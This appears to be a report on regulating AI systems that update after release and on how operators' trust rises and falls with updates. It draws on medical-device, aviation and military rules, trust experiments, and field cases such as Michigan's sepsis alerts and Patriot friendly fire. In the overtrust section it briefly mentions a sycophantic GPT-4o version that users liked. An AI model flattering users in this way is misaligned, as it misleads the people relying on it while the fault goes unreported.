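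### China: locked in use

In China, a medical algorithm must stay locked while doctors use it, and the same input must always give the same result. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026), the country's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, normally treats a change to the algorithm itself as major and requires a new review. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major when the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Otherwise it is minor, and the manufacturer handles it through its own quality system.

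The last registered version is another fixed reference, so a series of minor changes cannot drift far without triggering a review, at least if the test is large enough to detect the drift. Relying on statistical significance is less sensible. As in the earlier example, a version that gets five more of 100 cases wrong and corrects none has not changed significantly. But if 500 of 10,000 cases flip between right and wrong, a gain of half a percentage point is significant. Taken literally, the rule would let the harmful update through and send the harmless one for review, unless the regulator also controls the size of the test.

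### The European Union: two laws and moving dates

AI medical devices in the EU fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Before they go on sale, many have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the legal requirements and often involves an independent body.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to counter any feedback loops that remain. For a sepsis model, these would include the loop in which alerts prompt orders and the next version learns from those orders. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. But changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial, which makes this provision similar to a PCCP.

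Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that it is still an open question how precisely a provider has to define those changes. Until standards settle this, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance figures in the documentation. Read strictly, this would mean that even a clear improvement needs a new assessment unless the provider had planned for it.

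Khan and Saeed also consider a case in which the health organisation itself changes nothing. It has built a triage assistant for patients on another company's language model, and after that company retrains the model, the assistant ranks some patients differently. Khan and Saeed would have the organisation return to the last validated version while it tests the new one. They also recommend a contract that obliges the supplier to announce such changes, because otherwise the organisation might first learn of them from its patients.

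These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices and other regulated products has until 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same dates and mentions a grace period for systems already on the market, which stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. This gives their makers a reason to avoid such changes.

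The Medical Device Regulation has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn by themselves, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, welcome the idea but think it covers too little, because a manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees. That leaves out models that learn from whatever data they receive and agents that consult databases other people keep updating. The proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026.

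### The United Kingdom: L-plates

In October 2023, the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) and its US and Canadian counterparts published five principles for these plans in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. In September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed a different approach, staged authorisation, nicknamed the "L-plate" after the sign on a learner driver's car. Under a staged scheme, a product starts with limited permission and is given more as evidence from real use comes in.

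Despite the name, the model does not have to be learning, because a locked model can also start with limited permission. If the model does change, the results that qualified it for one stage no longer show how it performs after retraining. A staged scheme would therefore have to lock the model during each stage or agree on tests for updates in advance, as a PCCP does. Combining staged permission with a PCCP could work well, because a PCCP alone gives no evidence about how doctors respond to a new version.

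### Aircraft: frozen before approval

Outside research, aviation authorities have not allowed AI to keep learning in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train on the ground and freeze before approval, and excludes learning during operation. In its roadmap of the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and treats them as separate safety problems. Neither document offers a general method for approving "learning" AI. The F-15 flights were research under strict limits, so they set no precedent for airliners.

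A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model by collecting flight data, retraining the model on the ground and applying for approval of the new version. But freezing the model rules out adapting within seconds to unforeseen damage, which was the F-15 project's original purpose. Designers can recover part of this benefit by testing several fixed controllers in advance and letting the aircraft switch between them, but only for failures they anticipated.

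Airlines can probably accept this caution more easily than hospitals, because the physics that a flight controller relies on doesn't change. A sepsis model approved ten years ago would now be used with different treatments, record systems and patients.

### Weapons: test again after a change

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems takes the older approach of retesting after a change. Any change to a weapon after operational testing, including one that comes from machine learning, calls for new verification, validation and testing as needed to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must run regression tests on the software, automated where feasible, and look for new operating states, or modes the weapon can enter. Each new or altered state must then undergo further tests.

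Looking for new states works better for conventional software than for neural networks. Suppose a drone can search, track a target or return to base, and engineers retrain the network that recognises vehicles. The drone keeps the same three modes and moves between them in the same way, but it may now track ambulances. Testers would catch this only if the regression suite included pictures of ambulances. The directive lets testers choose what goes in the suite, so the protection it offers depends on the kind of test cases discussed earlier.

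The directive covers weapons but not other military uses of AI, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing covers AI-enabled systems in general. It treats testing as continuing after a system enters service, because the model or its surroundings may change. But the guidebook is advisory, so a programme short of time or money can set it aside more easily than a directive.

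Retesting delays do the most harm in war, where an opponent deliberately changes conditions. If the enemy repaints its vehicles and the updated model needs three weeks of tests, soldiers spend that time using a model that no longer recognises the vehicles. Agreeing in advance on which tests to run and who must sign off would save the time spent making those decisions, though the tests would take just as long.

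### Whether to lock

The main arguments for locking a model concern evidence. A locked model is the same one the regulator examined, every month of normal use adds to its performance record, and investigators can reproduce a mistake by entering the same data again. Nobody can corrupt it through its training data after release. Doctors can also learn how it tends to behave, including which errors it tends to make.

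*A decade of review in global regulation and research* accepts that locking a model offers certainty about the product on sale, but objects that it gives up much of what the technology can do and that applying for approval of an improvement takes too long. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, add that static models gradually lose accuracy. This decline can go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues point out that nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy to FDA, so the agency's database of adverse events does not capture it.

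Locking a model risks a gradual loss of accuracy, while updating it risks a sudden one. Suppose a locked model starts at 90% accuracy and loses half a point a month. Over a year it averages 87%. Another model retrains every month to recover lost accuracy, but each update has a 2% chance of being bad, which lowers accuracy by 20 points for a week before the hospital notices and rolls back. This model averages about 89.7%, so it is clearly better for most patients. But it has a 22% chance of at least one bad week in the year (1 − 0.98¹²), and during that week it is right only 70% of the time.

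The better choice depends on how quickly someone would notice the bad week. If the hospital took six months to notice instead of one week, the average advantage would largely disappear, because a single bad update would lower the model's average for the year by ten points. Continuous learning is therefore easiest to defend where correct answers arrive quickly and an old version is ready to take over, as with an insulin pump, and hardest where answers come late and a mistake can't be undone. For most diagnostic AI, planned updates that a person releases seem better for now, and the low uptake of PCCPs suggests that manufacturers are changing their models even less than the rules allow.

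## How operators gain and lose trust in a system that changes

An update can pass its tests and get regulatory approval but still make a nurse or pilot perform worse, because what they learned about the old version no longer applies. If they respond by ignoring the system, they don't benefit from its improvements.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something, such as a machine, will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. A person can have one without the other. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and an overworked nurse may follow an alarm that she doubts.

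Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for US military testers, describes it as how much someone or something should be trusted. It depends on the task, the surroundings and the risk. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that is too high "overtrust" and trust that is too low "distrust".

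An operator's trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be too high or too low for some inputs. Suppose the delivery firm's postcode reader gets 99.9% of printed labels right but only 90% of handwritten ones, and a tenth of labels are handwritten. A clerk who expects it to be right 99% of the time is correct overall, but trusts it far too much on handwriting. Lee and See therefore also consider the specificity of trust, meaning how well it distinguishes between a system's functions and between moments in time. Specificity over time matters most for an adaptive system, because trust formed last month may not suit the current version.

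Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one shift out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal shifts. Operators then get about ten false alarms for each real one. If retraining raises the false alarm rate to 2%, they get about twenty.

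Refusing to use a bad system is not disuse. The word applies only when the system would have helped.

### How an update could end in refusal

The argument that adaptation leads to disuse has five steps:

1. Operators learn from experience where they can rely on a system.
2. An update changes where the system fails, and the operators do not know it.
3. The resulting errors are unexpected, and they cost more trust than successes earn.
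4. Operators who trust the system less use it less.
5. Operators who do not use it never see it working well, so their trust does not recover.

If every step held for every operator, frequent updates would eventually make operators stop using even a system that kept improving. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

### When a better model makes the team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people learn where a system fails and what happens when an update changes where it fails. Online workers judged whether invented objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. But by seeing the results, they could learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, for example blue squares.

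For each object, a worker could either accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed perfectly and earn nothing. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, so accepting every answer earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and only workers who learned when to accept could expect to make money.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the new version got wrong only some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For another group, the update introduced new kinds of error, and these workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version. They had to relearn when to accept Marvin's answers, and their results dipped before stabilising.

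This is good evidence for the first two steps, at least for simple, consistent errors. It provides little evidence about the other steps, because the experiment measured earnings and not trust.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the new one gets 90 right, including 74 of those 80. Its compatibility is 74/80 = 92.5%. That is only five percentage points above the lowest score possible with these accuracies, 87.5%, which would occur if all ten of the new version's errors were on cases the old version got right.

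The update halves the number of errors from 20 to 10, but six of the ten are in cases that the operator had learned to accept. At Marvin's rates, an operator who accepted exactly the 80 cases the system got right used to earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Accepting the same cases now earns the operator 74 × 4 − 6 × 16 = 200 cents, more than a third less.

The score counts every new error, which suits a product with many users. Bansal and colleagues also define a local version, which counts new errors only in cases where a particular user trusted the old system. If a nurse always double-checks the sepsis scores of transplant patients, new errors on those patients won't mislead her.

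Researchers tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by training models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The AUROC rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Most updates add far less data, so these scores probably exaggerate the usual disruption, but they show that better performance doesn't guarantee compatibility.

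### What people do after seeing a model err

The best-known evidence on how errors affect trust comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one, 361 people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Before the paid round, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off it was. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

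The model was the better choice in all five experiments. Among people who saw both sets of forecasts in the student task, its average error was 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for the people. In a task about air passenger numbers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Even so, participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model outperform the people, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

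In the student task, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who had watched the model make forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. The two groups' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 and 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

So people forgave their own larger errors more readily than the model's smaller ones. This falls short of the third step of the argument, because Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary the mix of successes and errors, so their results do not show how many successes make up for one error. An average miss of 23 points is also large, and some participants may have expected a better model, in which case their loss of confidence was partly a correction of that expectation.

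Users' expectations seem to affect how their trust changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of repeated work with an AI, cites research arguing that changes in trust follow these expectations and not just outcomes. Razin and Alexander describe a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect too much of a machine and then forgive few of its errors. Such people would lose a lot of trust if new errors followed a long run of good results. But Dietvorst's model never changed, so applying Dietvorst's result to updates is an inference, though a reasonable one.

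### How low trust can sustain itself

Lee and See report that when people ran simulated industrial plants in experiments, their trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. A simple equation, in which a fault's effect is largest at first and then fades, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

Suppose a driver's trust in a route planner moves 20% of the way toward the planner's true reliability each day. The planner is right 95% of the time, and the driver knows this. Then an update cuts its accuracy to 70%. Five days later the driver still expects about 78%, which is too high. If the firm restores the accuracy to 95% that night, the driver expects only about 90% after another five days, which is too low. With an update like these every few days, the driver's trust would always be out of date, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

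In this example trust eventually recovers because the driver keeps using the planner. It may not recover if drivers switch the planner off whenever their trust falls below 50%. After a bad week, one driver's trust might be 52% and another's 48%. Once the firm has fixed the planner, the first driver's trust climbs to about 90% in ten days. The second driver has switched it off, so never sees the improvement and stays at 48%. Lee and See think that such a loop may explain why some operators settle on fully automatic control and others on fully manual. A learning algorithm can have the same problem when it stops choosing the best route after a few unlucky days.

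Operators who stop relying on automation can miss later improvements in it, and how easily this happens depends on what the automation does. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it. A nurse who has stopped acting on sepsis alerts still receives them, so she may notice that they have improved if she still reads them.

Trust also predicts use less strongly than the argument suggests. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38% to 44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, with a standardised effect of 0.21. Participants' prior opinions had a larger effect, at 0.48.

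### Evidence that people trust too much

Many studies find the opposite of algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

This conflicts less with Dietvorst's results than it appears to, because participants who had not yet seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70). People may well favour algorithms until they watch one fail. If so, new users would be prone to overtrust the system, and experienced users who have met an unexpected error would be more likely to distrust it.

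Experience does not always correct overtrust, however. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and authority to stop both engagements, but the Army had trained them to trust the system, and its earlier successes had made them more confident in it. The pre-war tests had included hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks, but the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features missing from the tests.

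Overtrust weakens the third step of the argument. Operators who assume that the system is right may not notice a new error, so the error doesn't reduce their trust. For example, many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In an adaptive system, overtrust can be worse than disuse because the fault stays in service and nobody complains.

### Telling people that the system has changed

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement, especially when they helped make it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 online volunteers corrected a software agent that had to collect coloured balls on a grid and avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the software used the corrections to pick a new version of the agent, which the volunteers knew could be worse.

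One group received only a notice of the update, and the new version took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When the new version was worse across a standard set of 18 boards, volunteers who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected were right 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. An update can fix what users complained about and make the system worse elsewhere, but replaying the board they corrected shows only the fix. Yet these volunteers rated the replay higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation of an update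 works.

Volunteers who saw the largest differences between versions also ended up with better agents than those who got only a notice, with average scores of 9.77 and 8.11. Part of that gap must come from the experiment's rules, because the notice-only group could not reject an update. More than a quarter of the harmful updates still went undetected with this method, even though everyone knew how the game was scored. A hospital would first have to find the patients for whom the difference between versions matters most.

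An operator's impression that an update has improved a system is weak evidence that it has, because announcing an update can affect people's perceptions even when the system hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the experimenters told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between three rounds of a classification task. A 45-second pause for the supposed update made this believable, but the accuracy stayed the same throughout. As the title states, giving feedback still affected perceived accuracy and trust, and the effect depended on how subjective the task was.

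Notices may still help repair trust. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, which found that merely telling users a model has been updated can help trust recover after failures. This is useful if the update fixed the fault, but 35% of the updates in Solomon's notice-only group brought no improvement across the boards, and a reassuring notice would have misled users about those.

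### Letting people adjust the output

Another way to keep people using a model is to give them some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test. When they had to accept a statistical model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it.

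The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 online workers, 47% of those offered a model they could not change chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 points. In the 2-point group, people who used the model changed its forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. In a final experiment, people who could adjust the model were more tolerant of errors and more willing to keep using it.

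Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by 2 points is an effective remedy for disuse, but it does not calibrate their trust. The model's average error was about 17.5 points, so the adjustment could barely correct it. People used the model more because they had some control, whether or not more trust was warranted. This helped here because the model forecast better than they did, but the same control would presumably also keep people using a model that an update had damaged.

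### Who took part in the experiments

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Dietvorst's participants were visitors to a university laboratory and online workers, Bansal's were online workers, and Solomon's were online volunteers without expertise in the task. None of the three teams studied trained operators who had used a system for months and then received a new version of it.

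Trained operators may well react differently than the participants in these experiments. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Professionals also have colleagues who warn them about faults, procedures that require them to use a system, and careers that depend on the result. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an update can confuse users, but weaker evidence of how often it would make a hospital ward or a flight crew stop using a system.

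### More reliable, or easier to anticipate

Developers can respond to these problems by making the system fail less often or by making its failures easier to anticipate. Update gates, monitors and rollback mostly make failures less frequent. That alone may not be enough, because in Bansal's experiment the group with incompatible updates had a more accurate AI and still did worse.

Bansal and colleagues make updates easier to anticipate by changing the training objective:

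new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases that the old version got right).

With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. On the three data sets, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance considerably.

The best compromise depends on how often the system changes. The earlier update raised accuracy from 80% to 90% but introduced six new errors. If the developer could instead release a version that is 88% accurate and makes no new errors, an operator who keeps the old habits would earn 320 cents per 100 cases with it, compared with 200 with the 90% version. An operator who has learned the version perfectly would earn 352 cents with the 88% version and 360 with the 90% version. If learning takes 100 cases, the operator using the 90% version is 120 cents behind at the end of that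 period. The operator then gains 8 cents per 100 cases and needs another 1,500 cases to catch up. If the next update arrives before then, the 88% version is the better choice.

When a developer releases several versions a day, as Cursor does, users have little chance to learn the weak spots of any one of them. They can learn only what stays the same across versions. The developer could therefore keep some behaviour fixed, or save the changes users will notice for occasional releases and explain them clearly. The explanation should be short, because Razin and Alexander warn that more transparency can add to operators' workload and even lower trust in a system that deserves it. They also point out that vendors benefit from raising trust as far as possible, whereas a tester should want trust to match the system's reliability.

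Advice can also change too often within a single task. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented case in which an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep altering the order, or the controllers cannot understand it in time, they may start to ignore the system. They may also follow it without understanding it, which would be misuse. Designers could make the software keep its current recommendation until a new one is better by a set margin. The paper analyses what could go wrong rather than reporting an experiment, but the remedy is easy to test.

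Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept recommendations. The delivery firm could record how often its clerks override the postcode reader, separately for each version and kind of label, and check a sample of those overrides against the correct postcodes. If overrides rise on labels that the new version reads correctly, the clerks are drifting into disuse of the reader. They are trusting it too much if overrides stay flat on labels that it has begun to misread.

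## When people stop using a system already in the field

An operator can quietly ignore a system, or an organisation can restrict it or switch it off for everyone. The cases below all involve fixed systems, which did not learn in use, so any lessons for adaptive systems are inferences. But unlike most laboratory experiments on trust, these cases involve trained professionals whose decisions could lead to deaths.

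### Warnings that pilots learned to doubt

In some crashes, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground because nobody notices in time. In the 1970s, the US began requiring airliners to carry a system that warns the crew of this danger. Early versions measured height with a radio beam pointing down, so they could not detect a mountain ahead and judged the danger from how quickly the ground was getting closer. A normal approach over a ridge could therefore set off a false alarm.

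In November 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 hit hills near Madrid, killing 181 people. Investigators listed the crew's failure to act on the ground proximity warning among the contributing factors. No one knows whether earlier false alarms had made the crew slow to react. Each crew decides alone, in a few seconds, whether to act on a warning, so most ignored warnings probably leave no record unless the aircraft crashes.

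In the 1990s, manufacturers reduced the problem by adding a stored map of the terrain to the equipment, which allowed earlier warnings with fewer false alarms. Fighter pilots had similar trouble. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that the aircraft's older warning system usually triggered late and also gave false "pull up" calls.

### The sepsis alarm that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported receiving too many. The hospital was using a locked model on a patient population that had changed. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the hospital's AI governing committee made the decision to pause the alerts.

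Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day:

| Week starting, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
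| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and many of the healthier patients were no longer in hospital. If nothing else had changed, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% (953/6,634). It was 21% by the third week, so the model was also producing about 400 more alerts a day.

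The nurses were right about the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so it is unclear whether that had also declined. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short-staffed. They do not report whether or when Michigan switched the alerts back on, but the hospital later adopted the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

### Patriot: too much trust, then calls for restriction

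The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 had trusted their system too much. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the system also shot down nine Iraqi missiles and wrongly tracked a third friendly aircraft, a US fighter, which responded by bombing a radar.

A low error rate can still produce this result. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights passed within range. Two mistakes would then be an error rate of only 1 in 10,000, even though 2 of the 11 targets destroyed were friendly. A test with 500 simulated friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing such an error. The crews could see the system succeed against missiles, but they could not tell from this how it would treat friendly aircraft.

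In 2004, the head of the Army's air defence branch asked researchers to look into what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, reported that the Patriot missile system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The Board also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment and was puzzled that this familiar problem had never received "a robust fix" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

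The Board still called Patriot a substantial success, so it was arguing for restricting the system, not withdrawing it. But giving operators more control helps only if they can use it well. The Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Such a crew may approve whatever the system recommends, and adding an approval button would not change that.

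### What happened to the SWORDS robots

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun, which a soldier fired by remote control. The US Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007. In April 2008, *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled them out because a gun had moved without a command. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) made it sound as if the robots had turned against their own soldiers.

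The Army had not withdrawn the SWORDS robots. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reports that Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the programme, said by email that they were still deployed. A spokesperson for Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, called the story "an urban legend". She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, the robot slid down a slope after its motor overheated and shut down.

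However, Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the Army kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags because its senior leaders had safety concerns about sending them on combat missions. Fahey said at a conference that the turret had moved on its own, though the gun had never fired without a command, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, quotes another programme official, who said that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired the gun in combat. The official also mentioned unsolved technical problems and a lack of funding.

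These accounts disagree about how far the technical problems had been solved, possibly because the repairs fixed the known faults without restoring the leaders' confidence. The case is weak evidence about the soldiers who operated the robots, because their superiors made the decision and "everybody" was one official's impression.

The restriction also made it harder to regain confidence. A Foster-Miller executive told Magnuson that the Army could not work out tactics for armed robots until it had enough of them to train with. The Army had authorised buying 80 more but had not sought the money. No one was gaining new experience that could change their mind, as with the driver who switches off a route planner.

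### A system that pilots accepted

In September 2014, the US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16s. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Unlike a warning, this can save a pilot who is disoriented or has passed out from high acceleration. The system was designed so that it could have prevented up to 98% of past ground collisions.

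Pilots were wary of the Air Force's collision avoidance system because it takes over the aircraft, and they can switch it off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid the collision. Putting collision avoidance last can prevent more crashes if it keeps pilots from switching the system off. For example, if a system stops 98% of crashes when on but is switched off on 30% of flights, it would prevent only about 69% overall. A system that stops 90% and always stays on would prevent more.

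To avoid unwanted interventions, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out how long before the last possible moment the system could act without annoying the pilot, and they called this period the nuisance budget.

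They measured the margin in time, while earlier systems had used height. Suppose pilots accept an intervention up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time, and one descending at 200 metres per second covers 300. A fixed margin of 300 metres would therefore suit the faster aircraft, but the system would intervene in the slower one three seconds before the last possible moment, which its pilot would find a nuisance.

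Pilots can also see an intervention coming, because two arrows on the display move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. The system then levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, as pilots are trained to do. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms mattered most to their trust. The arrows, the familiar manoeuvre and experience of the system's reliability also helped.

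These pilots may have been unusually favourable. They had extensive experience with the system, and their base, Edwards, had lost a test pilot to this kind of crash in 2001, as the U.S. Air Force recounts. A survey of 142 F-16 pilots from ordinary squadrons linked trust to the pilots' characteristics, the situation and what they had learned about the system. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* dates the survey to shortly after the system's introduction, too early to measure how later rescues affected opinion.

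The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. Such rescues probably help acceptance, because other pilots can see what would have happened without the system. The benefit of a sepsis alarm is rarely as clear, because the patient might have recovered anyway. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Air Force technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026. This continued investment shows that the Air Force values the system, but not how often pilots leave it on.

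Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them fly closer to the ground.

### Whether to test for trust

US defence testers broadly agree that a system is of little use if operators refuse to work with it. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland defence research centre, recommends that testers check whether operators use a system appropriately. This includes looking for operators who ignore useful functions or rely on the system too much.

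The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, prefers the term "justified confidence", meaning confidence based on direct evidence from design and operational tests. Aircrews usually trust new hardware from the start because the Air Force's testers have built up a record over 70 years, but AI has no such record. The committee expects operators' acceptance of AI to be "neither instantaneous nor permanent", and expects their confidence to vary with the task and the system's past performance.

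Razin and Alexander argue that testers cannot assess trust or trustworthiness just once, or separately from the people involved. Their review also shows why trust is hard to use as a target. There are over 100 definitions of trust in technology, and researchers have proposed more than 60 ways to measure trust in AI and autonomous systems. Even a pretence of transparency can increase trust, so a vendor could raise its system's trust score without improving the system.

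The two positions differ less than they seem to. The National Academies recommend a definition under which a system is trustworthy only if its intended users use it correctly and dependably. Testers cannot establish that they do without watching people use the system.

They could record decisions instead of relying on trust ratings. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and two operators each accept 90:

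| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Operator B | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Two operators, A and B, might give the system the same trust rating and rely on it equally often, even though A acts on nine wrong recommendations and rejects nine good ones, while B makes each mistake only twice. Measuring justified confidence in the system would not reveal this difference either, because both operators use the same system.

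Such a test would also go out of date as an adaptive system changes. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) calls for routine tests with people after "meaningful software changes", but acknowledges that someone still has to define "meaningful". One option is to repeat the user test whenever an update's compatibility score falls below a set level. Someone must also be responsible for these tests. ARLIS notes that a military contractor is typically responsible for a system's performance only until it enters service, but a system that keeps learning has no final delivery.

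### What fixed systems suggest about adaptive ones

The Michigan case best supports applying these cases to adaptive systems. The nurses faced an alarm whose behaviour changed within weeks, and a bad update that doubled the share of patients with alerts would have looked much the same to them. SWORDS also suggests that fixing a fault may not restore confidence, and the same would apply when a later update removes a fault.

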